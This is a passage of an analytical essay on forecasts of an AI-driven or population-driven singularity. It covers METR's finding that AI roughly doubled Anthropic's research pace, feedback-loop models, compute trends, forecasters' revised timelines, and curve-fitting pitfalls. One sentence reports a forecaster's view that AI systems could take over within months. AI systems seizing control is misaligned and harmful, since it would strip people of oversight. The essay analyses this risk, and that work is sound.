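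In its stock market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of the same report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

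METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. With an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, nobody can identify the month in which a company passes two.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

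Cotra argues, by working backwards from the overall pace of AI progress, that doubling that pace requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers.

The first step separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so their growth rates add. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If training computation keeps its old pace, doubling total progress from two units to four requires software to improve three times as fast. If software normally contributes two units out of three, doubling the total to six requires five from software, or 2.5 times its old rate. Cotra arrives at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

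The second step treats researchers and experiments as separate inputs. If both matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, research speeds up by only the square root of the increase in researchers' speed. Researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast for software to improve two to three times as fast.

The third step allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, they may be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Having ten times as many researchers would not achieve the same, because people have to coordinate and some steps must follow others.

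Informal polls of Anthropic staff gave a figure as high as twelve in October 2026, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. The match is weak evidence because people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, and METR gave the polls little weight. In an earlier METR experiment, in early 2025, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

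A calculation from the amount of code gives a lower number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note with which some METR colleagues disagreed, Kwa (2026) supposed that researchers had previously spent half their time coding. If code and other work combine in the standard way, with neither able to replace the other completely, a researcher's total speed rises by

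8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result of 2.8 hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code, and to about 2 if AI also uses nearly twice as many lines of code for the same job. It rises to 3.2 if AI makes all other work 1.3 times as fast.

By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up from coding alone would take a hundred times as much code. Some of the gap between Kwa's estimate and Cotra's may be real growth, since Kwa's is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn, and code output had risen from 2.5 to 8 times its old level in about six months. But an increase in the speed-up from under threefold to tenfold by October would mean that AI had begun to help greatly with designing and interpreting experiments, which the amount of code doesn't measure. If it has not, then either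 METR's estimate of a doubling is too high or AI caused less of the doubling than METR thinks.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra then supposes that the acceleration compounds, with better AI making researchers faster still, so that they produce better AI sooner. She writes that the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Yudkowsky's series shows how a doubled pace could lead to a singularity. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If every further two years' worth of progress doubled the pace again, the next two years' worth would take six months, the one after that three months, and infinitely many would fit into a single year. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old rate, that same year would bring only two more years' worth.

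The published data do not show a second doubling. METR compared the rate of progress before October 2025 with the rate after it, and a single change of pace cannot show how the next would depend on it. The case for compounding rests on the mechanism, in which AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot see the evidence that matters most for the extrapolation.

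### Measuring the strength of the loop

A feedback loop can exist but be too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) represents AI progress as a network of such loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities.

Suppose that 1% better AI makes research 0.5% more productive, and that this in turn makes AI 0.4% better. The strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The original 1% brings another 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. At a strength of 1, every gain produces another of the same size, and above 1 the gains grow. For a strength below 1, the total effect on the pace of progress is

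pace with the loop / pace without it = 1 / (1 − strength)

Wu's rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes more definitely that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger for this to happen. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but he does not expect an intelligence explosion. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the result.

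Both were published in September 2026, before METR's assessment. A loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which by the formula speeds up progress by only 11% to 25%. If AI has really made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the strength is about 0.4, well above Naam's estimate but still less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. The formula assumes that the pace has settled, so it would mislead if the share of research that AI can do is still rising quickly.

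This rising share explains part of the disagreement with Eth and Davidson. Their r applies to a future in which AI does all the research. While people still do essential parts of it, the loop is weaker than r, so r could be above 1 even if the strength of today's loop is far below 1. A weak loop in 2026 is therefore good evidence against an explosion already under way, but poor evidence about what would follow full automation.

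Wu also distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems might become very good at the tasks that raise scores in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. The feedback loop could then sustain itself for those narrow capabilities while leaving most of the economy unchanged. METR's estimate does not rule this out, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

### Slower growth in computing power

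AI assistance may be speeding up research, but growth in computing power has been slowing. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The effect on research depends on how much experiments matter. One formula that Kwa uses, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes the speed of research proportional to

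(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Sixfold growth in computing power then makes research 2.2 times as fast each year, and 2.5-fold growth makes it 1.5 times as fast. To make up the difference, AI would have to double the speed of researchers every year. Some of the speedup from better AI assistance may therefore only offset slower growth in computing power.

World chip sales are only a rough guide to one company's position, since a fast-growing company can buy a larger share of them. Newer chips are also especially good at running AI agents. Epoch AI found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but it expects growth to slow. More agents help research most if it is short of workers and least if it is short of large experiments.

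### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project made the largest documented change to its forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and named METR's report as the biggest reason.

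Their main threshold is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a leading company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously expected it soonest, had given even odds of it happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

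They interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
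| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first and third methods assume no further acceleration from automation, so their dates follow from extending the recent pace in a straight line, without a runaway loop. The full model allows for the loop and gives the earliest date. When the forecasters also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because the simulations that met this condition grew more slowly.

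The forecasters could not explain why their model had failed to predict the acceleration. The model gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong in ways that also affect the dates it predicts. Keeping only the simulations that match the new figure does not correct this, because those simulations may all leave out the real cause.

Other forecasters revised their views. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, whose ideas about AI and growth Alexander had passed on in 2019, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts differ by several years, but the forecasters were all responding to the same assessment of a single company. If that company's doubled pace turns out to come mostly from reasoning training that arrived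 late, most of these forecasters will have to push their dates back.

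## Why predicted singularity dates move

The main forecasts extend different curves and count different events as a singularity.

| Forecast | Equation | Threshold | Predicted date | Mechanism | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population, von Foerster and colleagues | Hyperbola, b about 1.01 | Infinite population | November 2026 | Larger populations cooperate better | Growth rate peaked in the 1960s; 8.3 billion people |
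| Population and share prices, Johansen and Sornette | Power law with oscillations | Change of regime | 2052 ± 10 | People, capital and technology feed one another | Population growth slowing; Dow far below forecast |
| World output, Hanson | Sum of exponentials | Growth some 150 times faster | About 2067–2120 | A new way of producing goods | No jump yet |
| World output, Roodman | Hyperbola with random shocks, b = 0.55 | Infinite output | 2047 | Output pays for more of every input, including technology | Growth about half what the curve implies |
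| US economy, Nordhaus | Model of computers replacing labour | Growth of 20% a year | A century or more away, if ever | Cheap computing takes over production | Growth far below 20% |
| Historical milestones, Korotayev | Hyperbola, 2.054/(2029 − t) | Turning point | 2029 | More people make more inventions | No agreed way to count new milestones |
| Computing per dollar, Kurzweil | Double exponential | Yearly output of machines a billion times all human brains | 2045 | Computers help design better computers | Computing per dollar behind the curve, AI ahead of most forecasts |
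| AI research, AI Futures Project | Several extended trends and a simulation | AI that can replace the best human researchers | 2027 | AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic's progress twice as fast as before; cause disputed |

Six of the eight dates fall between 2026 and 2060, but this is weak evidence that something will happen then. Population growing to infinity and a machine becoming able to do research are different events, so a forecast of one does not support a forecast of the other. Some of the dates also rely on overlapping data, since the world output series and Johansen and Sornette's fits both draw on the population record.

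Most of the proposed mechanisms are versions of the same feedback loop, in which growth leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more growth. Growth has been slower than predicted by the forecasts that relied on people to have the ideas. Forecasts that rely on machines have not yet been confirmed or refuted.

### Small errors in the exponent

By the time-left formula, a quantity growing at 3% a year reaches infinity in about 67 years if the growth exponent b is 0.5, and in about 83 years if b is 0.4. That difference of 0.1 in b is only twice the standard error of Roodman's estimate for world output.

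The date is equally sensitive to the growth rate. The World Bank's *Population Growth for World* reports that population grew by 1.36% in 1961, after a famine in China, and by 2.12% in 1963. With b = 1, the first rate gives a singularity in 2035 and the second gives one in 2010. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reports that the UN expects growth of 0.83% in 2026. At that rate, the same formula puts the singularity another 120 years away, although population was supposed to become infinite in 2026.

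A fit to a long record smooths out such swings, but it has to estimate the exponent and the date together, and a change in one can offset a change in the other, as in Johansen and Sornette's fixed-date fits. A US Census Bureau table of historical population estimates shows how far the date can move. The table's UN series gives 1.26 billion people in 1850, 1.65 billion in 1900 and 2.52 billion in 1950. The hyperbola through those three points has b = 1.3 and becomes infinite in 2016. Changing only the 1900 figure to 1.60 billion moves the date to 1986, and changing it to 1.70 billion moves the date to 2086. Other estimates for 1900 in the table range from 1.55 to 1.76 billion. At 1.76 billion, the curve is almost a plain exponential and becomes infinite around the year 2600.

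### Refitting the population record

Fixing b at 1 removes most of this freedom, because the inverse of population, 1/N, must then fall in a straight line. The next table applies this method to the UN series from 1750 to 1950, extended at ten-year intervals with rounded figures from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*. The middle column uses a least-squares line through all the figures up to the given year, and the last column uses only the figures for that year and twenty years earlier.

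| Last year of data | Singularity date from all data since 1750 | Singularity date from the last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2043 | 2042 |
| 1970 | 2039 | 2013 |
| 1990 | 2036 | 2035 |
| 2000 | 2036 | 2052 |
| 2020 | 2040 | 2092 |

The dates in the middle column change little, even though the fitted line no longer matches the actual population. When fitted to data up to 2020, the line gives a population of 11.8 billion for that year, when there were fewer than 8 billion people. The early figures largely determine the line because they lie far to the left and their inverses are large, so a shortfall of 4 billion people at the other end barely changes its slope. The date in the last column reflects the slowdown and moves 40 years later between 2000 and 2020. A forecaster who reports only the first kind of fit can keep predicting about the same date for decades after growth has stopped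 following the curve.

The same method can test the claim that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years. The UN's figures for 1750 and 1800 give a singularity in 2008, which is within that margin. Two other series in the Census Bureau's table give 2000 and 1975, and the full range of estimates is much wider. If the population grew from the lowest figure for 1750, 629 million, to the highest for 1800, 1,125 million, the date is 1863. The highest figure for 1750 is above the lowest for 1800, so that pairing implies a decline and gives no date. Scholars also produced these estimates long after Napoleon's death, so he could not have used them.

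### Three curves through the same points

Suppose a quantity is 100 in year 0 and 150 in year 20. A hyperbola with b = 1, an exponential and an S-curve with a ceiling of 600 can all pass through both points.

| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 123 |
| 20 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 40 | 300 | 225 | 214 |
| 55 | 1,200 | 305 | 269 |
| 60 | infinite | 338 | 288 |
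| 100 | – | 759 | 432 |

The hyperbola and the S-curve differ by less than 3% in year 10, but the hyperbola becomes infinite in year 60, and the S-curve's growth starts to slow in year 63.

Yakovenko notes that his equation for population before 2000 differs from the standard S-curve equation only in the sign of the N² term. That term hardly matters while N is small, so the curves start out close together and early data contain little information about the term's sign or size.

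Even a forecaster who knew that growth would follow an S-curve could not easily estimate its ceiling. If the ceiling in the example were 6,000 instead of 600, the value in year 10 would change by half a percent, but the turning point would move from year 63 to year 197. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that data from before an S-curve's turning point determine the initial growth rate well and the ceiling badly, while later data do the reverse. In one of their examples, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so even unlimited, perfect data from before then would not help to estimate the ceiling.

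They also estimated the ceiling of an S-curve from five noisy points in its first half, and repeated the process 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because they had assumed at the outset that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, a range whose average is 1.

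S-curve forecasts tend to place the turning point too early. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Forecasts of peak oil behaved similarly. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose. The review *Forecasting* (2020) explains that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. It recommends weighting the data in several ways and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling.

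An S-curve forecast is much more reliable once most of the curve is in the past. For US oil from traditional extraction, *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) had data covering 85% of the curve. It estimated the final total to within 2.8% and the midpoint, June 1976, to within three months.

### A plateau forecast for AI

The time horizons of AI systems show how quickly an S-curve fitted early can fail. METR's original study fitted an S-curve to its data and found a turning point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to 15 leading models and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because they minimised errors in the horizon itself while METR fitted its logarithm.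 They acknowledged that the comparison was not direct.

This kind of S-curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. Leading models had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours in mid-2025, so the fit implies a ceiling of three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in the data, had a horizon of almost five hours. METR's chart, as Nguyen and Fithian reproduce it, kept rising exponentially until its last update in May 2026.

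Ge and colleagues offered their date to show that the case for continued exponential growth was fragile, not as a rigorous forecast, and said that data alone could not rule out either curve. Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning, with turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. A product of several S-curves with staggered turning points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off. Developers must keep adding new components to maintain the earlier pace. The exponential record so far could therefore reflect either a lasting trend or a series of separate breakthroughs that might end.

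Forecasters who extended the exponential made the opposite mistake and predicted too little progress. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

These forecasts depend most on the longest tasks, where the measurements are weakest. In its January 2026 update, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Epoch compared eight curves on more measures, but it also could not choose among the accelerating ones.

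### Adding a ceiling to von Foerster's equation

World population has already passed the point where its growth rate peaked, so its ceiling should be easier to find. In 2010 the mathematician Brad Willms added the data since 1960 to the record that von Foerster and his co-authors had used. The longer record no longer supported their equation, and Willms proposed replacements that level off. One family of these, the hyperlogistic equation, can be written as

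dN/dt = a·N^(1+b)·(1 − N/K)^c

where K is the ceiling. While N is far below K, the last factor is close to 1 and the population follows von Foerster's hyperbola. As N approaches K, the last factor falls towards zero and growth stops. Willms used fits of this kind to predict how many people the planet can carry.

The same growth peak is compatible with different values of the ceiling, K. With b = 1, the growth rate is highest when N = K/(1 + c). The peak came in 1963, when there were about 3.2 billion people. If c is 1, the ceiling is 6.4 billion, which the population passed in about 2003. If c is 2 or 3, the ceiling is 9.6 or 12.7 billion. Only the shape of the slowdown after the peak can distinguish these cases. The equation has five adjustable constants, including the starting population, so many ceilings will fit a partial slowdown. The refit is strong evidence against the singularity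 but weaker evidence for any particular ceiling.

### Physical ceilings

Physical limits put a ceiling on growth that can be estimated without fitting a curve. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that, at 2% annual growth, the world economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

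Some readers objected that creativity can keep improving life without using more materials, and Karnofsky answered them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection is somewhat plausible for moderate growth, since a better medicine or program can be worth far more than its materials, but it is much harder to believe for growth by a factor of 10^70.

The calculation shows that present growth cannot persist for ten thousand years. It barely constrains growth this century, when a steady 2% a year would multiply output by only about seven. Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion that reaches the limits sooner.

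Energy sets a much closer limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. If Q is the waste heat, S the sunlight reaching the Earth (1,360 watts per square metre), A the share reflected (0.3) and T₀ the present temperature (288 kelvin), the warming is

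ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)·S))^(1/4) − 1]

They assume that warming of about 6°C is enough to risk a collapse of biodiversity, and that the planet starts to lose its water at 42°C. If energy use grows by about 1% a year, they find that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth.

The table uses their formula to show how much room is left, assuming energy use grows at the same rate as output. The hyperbola has b = 1 and starts at 2% growth, 50 years before its singularity date.

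| Limit | Possible growth from today | Reached at 2% a year | Reached at 30% a year | Reached on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C of warming from waste heat | 80-fold | 220 years | 17 years | 7 months before the singularity date |
| 6°C | 500-fold | 310 years | 24 years | 5 weeks before |
| 42°C | 4,300-fold | 420 years | 32 years | 4 days before |
| Karnofsky's limit | 3 × 10^70-fold | 8,200 years | 620 years | Far less than a second before |

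Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* similarly finds that water would boil at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives about 410 years if energy use grows 2.3% a year.

These dates also move when growth slows. In 1969 the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rate of the time, the heat people produce would be comparable with the energy from the sun in less than two hundred years. At 2% annual growth from today's level, that heat would take about 440 years to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Cleaner technology changes the dates less than slower growth does. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, and at best they add about 30% as much heat as fuel does. At 2% growth, that reduction delays any given amount of warming by about 60 years.

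The limits rule out infinity but remove only the very end of a hyperbola. In the table's example, growth passes 30% a year when the economy is 15 times its present size, well before waste heat warms the planet by even 1°C. At the 6°C limit, the economy is 500 times its present size and growing 1,000% a year. The limits therefore barely affect forecasts that use explosive growth as their threshold, though such growth could not last long. Karnofsky estimates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the limits of the galaxy within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so within 20 years.

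Growth can also slow long before it meets a physical limit, as population growth did when families had fewer children.
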